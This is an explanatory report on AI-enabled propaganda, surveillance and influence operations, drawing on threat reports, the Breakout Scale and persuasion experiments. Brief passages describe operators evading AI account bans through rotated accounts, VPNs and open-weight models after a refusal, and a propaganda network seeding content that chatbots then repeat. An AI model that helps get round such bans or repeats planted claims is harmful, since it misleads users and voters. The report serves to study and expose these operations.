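# AI-enabled disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale

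## What does this risk category cover, and what would show that AI makes it worse?

AI-enabled disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale is the risk that people and governments will use artificial intelligence to spread propaganda, manipulate politics, watch populations or censor them. These practices are all older than computers. AI adds cheap tools for them: language models that write text on request, generators that make deepfakes (images, audio or video of something that did not happen), and systems that recognise faces, sort messages or pick out posts for deletion. Propagandists and police forces already use such tools, but people disagree about how much the tools add to what these actors could do before.

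### The category and its neighbours

This category's name comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected AI risks listed by other researchers, companies and public bodies, and sorted them by type of harm. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 4.1 covers the use of AI for large-scale disinformation campaigns, malicious surveillance, and sophisticated or targeted automated censorship and propaganda, with the aim of steering political processes, public opinion or behaviour. Disinformation here means false or misleading content spread to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term that includes falsehoods people spread in good faith.

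Intent separates 4.1 from the entry on false or misleading information. A chatbot that mistakenly gives a voter the wrong polling date belongs under that entry, but a party worker who has the chatbot write the wrong date into ten thousand text messages belongs under 4.1. The entry on cyberattacks and weapons covers malicious software, new or improved weapons and mass physical harm, so it includes breaking into a party's mail server, while publishing doctored emails from that server is disinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation have their own entry, which covers people seeking a personal advantage over someone else. Using a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for money is fraud, but using a candidate's cloned voice to tell supporters to stay at home falls under 4.1 because it is an attempt to interfere with an election.

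Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some risks span several domains. For example, their longer description of 4.1 includes phishing messages in the cloned voice of a loved one, which looks like fraud by their definitions. (The website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* also swaps the numbers that the published paper gives fraud and cyberattacks, so it is safer to refer to them by name.) Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the field in much the same way in *International AI Safety Report*, treating influence and manipulation separately from criminal content, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, so a risk's inclusion is not evidence of its size.

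Slattery and colleagues put propaganda, surveillance and censorship in one category because together they can give someone control over what people see, hear and believe. A government or a campaign can use surveillance to learn whom to address and what worries them, propaganda to spread its message, and censorship to remove competing ones. The grouping makes most sense for a state that does all three. It fits less well elsewhere, because anyone with a laptop can run a small propaganda campaign, whereas watching a population takes cameras, access to networks and usually a police force. The evidence on propaganda and surveillance also differs, so it helps to consider them separately.

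### Uplift, and where to look for it

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than the same actor would achieve without it. If a propaganda office with fifty writers adopts a language model and publishes a thousand posts a day, the uplift is less than a thousand posts a day, because the office was already publishing and could have published more by hiring cheaper writers or pasting the same text many times.

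AI may provide uplift in speed, scale or depth. A team gains speed if it can answer a news event in six languages within an hour, when that once took two days. It gains scale if the same staff can run a thousand fake accounts instead of a hundred, or search a million messages instead of ten thousand. Depth is a change in the work itself. For example, a propagandist who barely speaks the audience's language can write like a native speaker, or an analyst can get a summary of someone's whole correspondence instead of a list of keyword matches. Speed and scale are fairly easy to measure, but depth, which may matter more, is harder.

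A gain at one stage of the work need not survive to the next. An influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics that usually hides who is behind it, runs through four stages:

1. Production: someone writes the posts or makes the video.
2. Distribution: accounts, websites or broadcasters put it out.
3. Exposure: real people see it.
4. Effect: some of those people change what they believe or do.

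Surveillance has a shorter chain of collection, analysis and action. A state first gathers messages, camera images or call records, then works out who is in them and what matters, and then acts, for example by deleting a post or arresting its author. Automated censorship follows the same steps at high speed. Analysis was long the bottleneck because, as Slattery and colleagues note, mass surveillance used to require extensive manual effort. Machine learning can now link and process large datasets far more cheaply than human analysts can. The familiar claim that AI lets a state read everyone's messages is about analysis. People who make it assume that the state already has the messages and can act on what it finds.

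For influence operations, the weak step in the argument is from producing more content to reaching more people. In an invented example, an operation's fake accounts can reach 2,000 real people, and each post has a 1% chance of being seen by any one of them. With 100 posts, the chance that a given person sees none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so roughly 1,270 people see at least one. If a language model raises output to 1,000 posts, almost all 2,000 people see at least one, so ten times as many posts reach only about 1.6 times as many people. Most of the extra output is repetition, because the average person now sees ten posts instead of one. (Repetition may have its own effect, which is a question for the last stage.) Even this increase in reach is generous, since it assumes that the platform doesn't notice the extra posts and that they don't crowd one another out. A single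 well-made post that a popular account shares with 200,000 followers would reach more people than either campaign. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the relation between the amount of content and the audience it reaches as complex and nonlinear.

A campaign's effect is even harder to establish. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) takes the strict view that only a change in behaviour counts, measured against what would probably have happened without the campaign. It treats platform metrics as useful but intermediate. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives two older examples of traceable impact. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside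 an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up, and neither protest would have happened without the agency. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. The second example is weaker evidence of impact because the percentage shows how common the belief was, but not how many people would have come to it without Soviet help.

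Lai and colleagues ask four questions of any study meant to improve on earlier work: whether it can reliably tell that AI made the content, whether it has an earlier baseline, whether the system it examines is controlled (such as a hospital or a court) or sprawling (such as a democracy), and how it accounts for other causes. Influence operations are hard to study on all four counts. The baseline is missing because most earlier work consists of separate investigations that haven't been standardized for comparison. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off experiments or surveys on narrow topics. A police database is closer to a controlled system and ought to be easier to study, but the governments concerned have little reason to open their records.

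### The Breakout Scale

Because effects are so hard to measure, investigators often measure spread instead. They usually use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) for comparing operations as they come to light, using data that others can check. Its six categories are based on how many platforms and communities an operation enters and who repeats the message. The table shows how an invented rumour that a mayor has secretly sold the city's waterworks would move up these categories.

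| Category | What puts an operation there | The rumour |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Fake accounts post it in a residents' group on Facebook |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The same residents also meet it on Telegram, or other Facebook groups take it up |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | Residents, party activists and environmentalists share it on Facebook, X and TikTok |
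| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A regional newspaper reports the story |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for parliament repeats it in a speech |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council suspends the water contract |

Most of this ladder measures how widely an operation spreads, which gives a rough idea of exposure. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. This makes the scale convenient but limits what it can show. Only Category Six concerns effects, and even there a call for violence qualifies an operation whether or not anyone heeds it. A high category also doesn't show uplift from AI. The rumour about the waterworks may reach parliament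 because it suits a candidate, and it would have suited the candidate just as well if a human had written it.

The scale also overlooks some operations, and AI could make this problem worse. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but misses those that work by joining a community or talking to people one at a time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised the same problem in April 2025 after finding that a firm had used Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. A persona that spends months befriending forty local officials would stay in Category One, however successful it was. A low score is therefore good evidence that an operation did not spread, but much weaker evidence that it failed if it was never meant to spread.

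### What forecasters expected

People worried about machine-written propaganda before there was good evidence of it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that had learned to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI declined to release the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It published a much smaller version instead. In May it released a medium-sized version and shared the larger ones with selected partners. It called this policy "staged release" and intended it to give people time to study each model before the next release. OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability out of circulation, because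 it thought many others could already train a system as good as the medium-sized one.

GPT-2 was of limited use for propaganda, because it produced reasonable text only about half the time on familiar topics and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. But OpenAI was alarmed by the trend towards fake content that costs less and less to make. Two years later, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged a future of AI-powered disinformation campaigns "likely inevitable", though not necessarily very disruptive if societies prepared.

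Goldstein and colleagues from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published the most careful of the early forecasts in January 2023, drawing on a workshop with 30 experts. They grouped their predictions by actors, behaviour and content.

About actors they predicted that a larger and more varied group of propagandists would appear, because language models lower the cost of entry, and that firms selling propaganda for hire would gain if they automated their writing. They backed the point about cost with a small model. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour, *r* the number of machine-written posts a person can review in an hour, *p* the share of those that are usable, and *c* the machine's cost per post. A human-written post costs *w*/*h*. To get one usable post from the machine, the operator must generate and review 1/*p* of them, at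 a cost of (*c* + *w*/*r*)/*p*. When *c* is negligible, the machine is cheaper if

*r*/*h* > 1/*p*.

Someone who earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts an hour produces them at $2 each. If the same person can review a hundred AI-written posts an hour and one in five is usable, each usable post costs $1. If half are usable, as with GPT-2, each costs 40 cents. AI saves money in this example as long as the reviewer finds more than ten usable posts an hour, which is easy to achieve and gets easier as models improve. But these figures cover only writing. An operator must still obtain accounts and get the posts in front of people, so halving the writing cost may reduce the total only slightly.

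Goldstein and colleagues expected behaviour to change in three ways. Campaigns would grow, costly tactics such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others would become cheaper, and new tactics would appear. The most important of these would be chatbots that argue with people one to one and adjust as they go, the kind of influence the Breakout Scale measures worst. Experiments had already shown that machine text could pass as human in real correspondence. In one, researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no difference on others.

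The predictions about content were that messages would become more credible and persuasive, especially from propagandists who do not know the language or culture of their targets, and that campaigns would be harder to discover. Investigators had often caught operations by spotting repeated text. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, planted stories and passed them through intermediaries until real people repeated them, a practice called narrative laundering. It was exposed when its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor noticed. With a language model, the operators would not have needed to plagiarise. It is hard to test whether AI makes campaigns harder to discover, because if it does, the ones that investigators catch will tend to be the careless ones. Threat reports, in which companies describe misuse that they found and stopped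 on their own services, have the same bias.

Goldstein and colleagues were more confident about the direction of change than about its size. They had "high confidence" only that language models would be useful for influence operations, and they described later technical developments as plausible futures, not explicit forecasts. They covered only covert propaganda in text, not deepfakes, censorship or surveillance, so evidence on state surveillance can't be used to test their predictions.

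## What have investigators found when they caught influence operations using AI?

Most public knowledge of AI in real influence operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. An AI company can read the operators' requests, which often include drafts, plans and reports to superiors, while a social media platform sees only the finished posts and the accounts that posted them. OpenAI began publishing threat reports on such cases in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. Both companies rate an operation's spread on the six-category Breakout Scale.

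OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered five operations. OpenAI placed none of them above Category Two and found that its services had not significantly enlarged their audiences. Its later ratings vary more:

| Published | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | None above Two |
| October 2024 | "Stop News", a Russian operation | Three |
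| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese criticism of American technology policy | One |
| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon", Chinese posts blaming data centres for electricity prices | None given; "no evidence of meaningful breakout" |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, a Russian-run think tank | Lower end of Three |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America | Five |

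These ratings are less reliable than they look. OpenAI (2025) had put Stop News in Category Three largely because of its apparent "information partnerships" with other organisations. When the operation came back, its main African account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. AI had little to do with the more striking jump to Category Five in October 2026.

### The widest-reaching case

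OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Dark Clark, an operation run from Russia that targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other countries. In Peru, its operators posed as education officials and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school seems to have complied, since a Peruvian outlet reported on its event. A Polish outlet then covered the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The politician's response made Dark Clark the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had come across, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). It was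 also the first that OpenAI rated Category Five, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a small part of the work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, mentions forged leaks and audio scripts, some of which appeared online. A few of the operation's false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials rebutted them. But the school story depended on an email in a false name, a few trusting teachers and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. A Spanish-speaking forger could have done the same without AI. The Category Five rating is therefore good evidence that Russian operations can still reach politicians, but almost no evidence that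 AI made them more effective. OpenAI itself wrote that Dark Clark and an Iranian operation it exposed at the same time "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

### What operators give to AI, and what they keep for people

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an Israeli "expert community" and ranked countries by a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the site. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. This is an awkward case for forecasters, who had expected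 language models to free propagandists from copying other people's work.

The operators copied real scholarship, perhaps because it gives a fake institute more authority than cheap AI filler does. Dark Clark's operators paid for such work. Using the invented identity "Mia Clark", they hired researchers in Latin America for a "Social Research Center" and published more than 60 articles through it. Many contained original research by people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

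The Iranian operation gives better evidence of uplift. It used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut because it produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. This is uplift in depth, though how much AI helped depends on the outlet. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 of the articles, but another persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior review. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views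 or replies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, copied a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude learn the activist's style from about 8,400 posts, then used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. The operators also analysed some 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. A skilled impersonator could do this for a few contacts, but a human team would need a long time to do this much reading and imitation. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, which shows how little weight the scale gives to private persuasion. Nobody knows whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

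### Publishing more and reaching more

Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases distinguish unusually clearly between how much an operation published and how many people it reached. In the first, Anthropic traced a network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network had about 70 invented news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. It used Claude to write original stories and to rewrite real ones with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed at readers on six continents. Most of the content that Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two.

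The second case is a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to turn supplied talking points into scripts, posts and briefings. These went out through Radio Lengo Songo, on 98.9 FM, and from there to Telegram channels and local news outlets. Anthropic rated this operation Category Four. The difference in reach came from the radio station, which already had an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, had created and funded it in 2017, years before Claude existed. The operator also used Claude to help run the station, by drafting employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, scoring staff articles and recommending whom to dismiss. The uplift from Claude was probably real, but it consisted of letting fewer people do a newsroom's work.

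Anthropic draws the same conclusion from all nine cases. Content reached the most real people where state media distributed it, and most other content drew little or no genuine engagement. Low reach may partly reflect Anthropic banning operators before they can find an audience. Anthropic describes the French network as disrupted early, but the network registered its sites in mid-2025 and the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the operators had at least several months to attract readers.

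OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian content farm that used ChatGPT to write posts for accounts on X and Telegram. Some of the posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The same model had written them all for the same operator, so AI could not explain the difference, which OpenAI attributed mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, had already said in 2024 that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem of distribution, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

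Other companies saw similar gains. Meta wrote in its threat report for the second quarter of 2024 that generative AI had given the covert networks it removed only incremental gains in productivity and content, and had not stopped Meta from finding them. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of influence operators' use of its Gemini model, mostly for research, writing and translation. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024. Microsoft's figure shows that adoption grew quickly, but it doesn't measure the content's effect. All three findings predate today's models, which write better and can run much more of an operation without help.

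One person in rural Bangladesh used AI to produce a volume of disinformation that would once have needed a small staff. The operator wrote a program that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The program produced at least 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and a second program scheduled YouTube videos, sometimes months ahead. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

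### Influence for hire

Goldstein and colleagues predicted that firms selling propaganda would benefit from automated writing, and investigators have repeatedly found such firms. The French agency changed its politics from site to site, apparently to suit its clients. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported the government there, but Anthropic couldn't establish who had commissioned them. One of the Chinese campaigns of June 2026 probably came from a private technology company working for provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In Kenya, an operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops.

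The most elaborate product was an election platform aimed at Malaysia, which the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri built using Claude. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and let clients set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the prime minister, but found no evidence that the campaign had reached authentic communities.

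AI can help a firm like this a great deal without helping its clients much. It lowers the firm's costs, and the firm can build a dashboard in days, fill it with views from its own accounts and bill the client for them. The client benefits only if voters saw the material. AI also makes it easier for a party with no propaganda staff to buy a campaign and deny involvement, which matters even if most of the campaigns on sale are poor.

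### Account bans as a defence

Companies usually ban the accounts behind these operations, but determined operators get around bans fairly easily. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Users in Russia, Iran and China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer access, connect through VPNs that hide their location. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists Stop News as another repeat offender.

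Refusals by the model have similar limits. In the case OpenAI published in February 2026, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had launched the campaign anyway. The reports described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, which no American company could stop them from using. They also suggest that the campaign still needed its staff even with AI.

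Bans work better as a way to expose operations. OpenAI started with some promotional posts and uncovered the whole Burke Institute, and the Middle East Monitor took down its fake authors' pages after their identity became public. AI companies can also pass account names and web addresses to the platforms, which can do more damage to an operation because they control distribution. This defence depends on operators using services that someone monitors. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a careful operator loses little capability by switching to one.

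### How far to trust the threat reports

Threat reports cover only the operators who got caught, some of whom were very careless. Iranian propagandists told Claude the names of their institutions, and Dark Clark's operators gave their secret reports to an American company for editing. An operator who runs a model privately, or who asks for nothing suspicious, leaves no such evidence. So the reports can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how well the best operators do it.

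Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, so they don't show how sophisticated misuse typically is. OpenAI had a direct interest in its June 2026 report, which covered influence operations targeting data centres and OpenAI itself under the heading "AI-enabled influence operations come for AI". The report acknowledges that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had and that the posts attracted almost no attention. Without that acknowledgement, a reader could easily mistake ordinary opposition to data centres for Chinese propaganda.

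Much of the remaining evidence comes from the operators' own accounts of their success. Lautman notes that in Dark Clark's reports, the operators exaggerated some results and took credit for events that had happened without them. Operators have an incentive to exaggerate because staff want to please their superiors and firms want to please their clients. Investigators can check a published article or a view count, but they can seldom check a claim about private influence. Anthropic's report is unclear on one such claim. In the overview, Anthropic describes testimony ghost-written for an operation linked to the United Arab Emirates as delivered in a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but in the detailed account it says it can't confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience.

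### Measurements from outside the companies

Threat reports almost never compare the same operation with and without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) does so for DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 the site began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' articles. Its operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in the published text, which helped the researchers date the change. The site then published more than twice as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

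This is the clearest measurement of how much AI helped a real operation. AI increased output without reducing quality, which is valuable to a propagandist, but it did not make each article more convincing. The site may also have received more money or new staff when it adopted AI, which could explain some of the increase. The study measured output and, through a survey, persuasiveness, but not how many more people read the site.

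DCWeekly had also carried stories for Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that specialises in narrative laundering. Its operators invent a scandal, often with a staged video of a supposed witness, plant it on an obscure site or account and rely on influencers to repeat it. A 2026 study in *PNAS* followed 11 of these stories on X and found that, on average, each accounted for about 8% of all posts about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in the following week. The French agency's thousands of articles, by contrast, went largely unnoticed. The posts don't show that people believed the stories, and the study doesn't isolate the contribution of AI, so a story could have done as well with a hired actor and a human writer.

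### Propaganda that chatbots repeat

Propagandists can also reach people through a chatbot's answers, even if they have no followers of their own. Concern about this centres on the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect their purpose is to fill search results and training data with Russian claims. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

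Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* and found a much lower figure. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, sometimes to debunk them. The references appeared mainly when a question was so narrow that reliable outlets had written little about it. The researchers found little evidence that the network had manipulated the models, and concluded that the chatbots referred to Russian sites because of gaps in reliable sources.

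The two results conflict less than the percentages suggest. NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had pushed, and some of its questions assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it. Its figure is closer to a measure of how chatbots perform on a hard test than of what an ordinary user would see. But a propagandist can also exploit a gap in reliable sources by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. The two sides disagree about the remedy. If the network has corrupted training data, developers need to filter out the corrupted material, but if chatbots lack good sources, they need to search better and decline to answer when only unreliable sites discuss a claim.

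In October 2026, chatbots repeated claims from a propaganda video about James Talarico, a Texas Democrat. Chatbots that search the web have trouble with new false stories about politicians, because the people who invent them publish first and fact-checkers need time to respond.

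## Has AI propaganda changed minds or elections, and do countermeasures work?

Threat reports can show what an operation published and roughly how far it spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers can test that in experiments by randomly assigning people to a persuasive chatbot or a harmless one and comparing the groups afterwards. In these experiments, AI changes minds readily, often better than skilled humans do. But there is no good evidence that AI propaganda has decided a real election.

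### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest of these studies. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved people 9.4 percentage points towards the position they argued for. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o also persuaded people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, so the posts and articles that most threat reports focus on are less persuasive than conversation.

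Personal tailoring helped very little. Giving models information about a participant's views, and in some versions their age and politics, added 0.4 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. This suggests that data like that of the firm that mapped Malaysian voters by race and religion would do little to make messages more persuasive, though it may still help a campaign choose whom to contact, which the experiment didn't test. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped more, raising its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

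Fact-checking rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. Still, false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested support for candidates instead of issues. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,000 Americans took part. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping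 Political Persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about ten points. These effects are larger than those of typical video adverts, but they measure changes in ratings rather than the share of voters who switched sides, and a Trump supporter whose rating of Harris rises from 5 to 9 will still vote for Trump.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots in this study also relied mainly on facts, but were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

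The methods that change people's opinions most are not necessarily the best at getting them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic such as recycling. Factual argument was among the best ways to change attitudes but the weakest of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the petition. AI may therefore be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would not show this.

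None of these results measures uplift, because they don't compare AI with the people a campaign could hire instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. Its advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

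Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. AI's lasting advantage over human debaters from one conversation was thus about 1.5 points. Its larger advantage may be scale, since a model can hold thousands of such conversations at a time and a debater only one.

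Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside a survey. From late 2024 they secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that the comments succeeded three to six times as often as human ones. Forum members had not consented, and after they protested, the researchers decided not to publish. The result is weak evidence because the researchers compared their comments with whatever other users wrote, on a forum for people open to persuasion, and counted public awards for changing someone's mind instead of measuring beliefs.

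### Why voters are harder to reach than participants

Survey participants get paid to start a conversation and usually finish it. In the contest with human experts, the conversations about political issues lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a voter scrolling past a post may look at it for two seconds, among unrelated content and opposing messages. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

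A chatbot that strongly persuades a few people has only a small effect on the electorate as a whole. Suppose a campaign contacts a million voters and 1% of them hold a full conversation with its chatbot. If each of those people moves ten points, the average shift across the million is 0.1 points. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of their effect remained after a month, which would leave about 0.03 points. That could still matter in an extremely close race, but a campaign would need to reach far more people to affect most elections.

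In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. This is a modest saving, and they judged that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale.

### Two famous deepfakes

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to buy votes. It spread during the legally required campaign pause, when the media could do little to rebut it. Šimečka's party won about 18% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's Smer, which won about 23%. Many commentators concluded that the deepfake had swung the election.

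The result doesn't show that the recording changed the outcome. Several polls had put Smer ahead before the recording appeared, and Slovak voters had many other reasons to back Fico, including distrust of institutions and opposition to military aid for Ukraine. To show an effect, researchers would need to know who heard the recording before voting and compare their votes with those of similar people who hadn't heard it. Progressive Slovakia may have lost some votes because of the recording, but nobody can say how many.

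The other case was in New Hampshire in January 2024. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, commissioned a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary. State officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. The robocall did not change the winner, because it could only have hurt Biden, who won easily as a write-in candidate. It may still have kept some people at home. The case is better evidence of how cheap voice cloning had become, since a magician made the recording for $150. Federal regulators later fined Kramer $6 million.

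### What the 2024 counts included and missed

Meta was one of several groups that tried to count AI content after the 2024 elections. It reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated around major elections. This figure excludes private messages and anything the fact-checkers did not select or did not recognise as AI-made. It is also a share of items, so a fake with ten million views counts the same as one with ten.

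The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 27 viral items across the British, French and European Parliament elections. It looked only for content that had spread widely, so the count excludes anything aimed at a small group. The items mostly reached people who already agreed with them, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. That makes it less likely that they changed many minds, but given the petition experiments, they may still have moved supporters to act.

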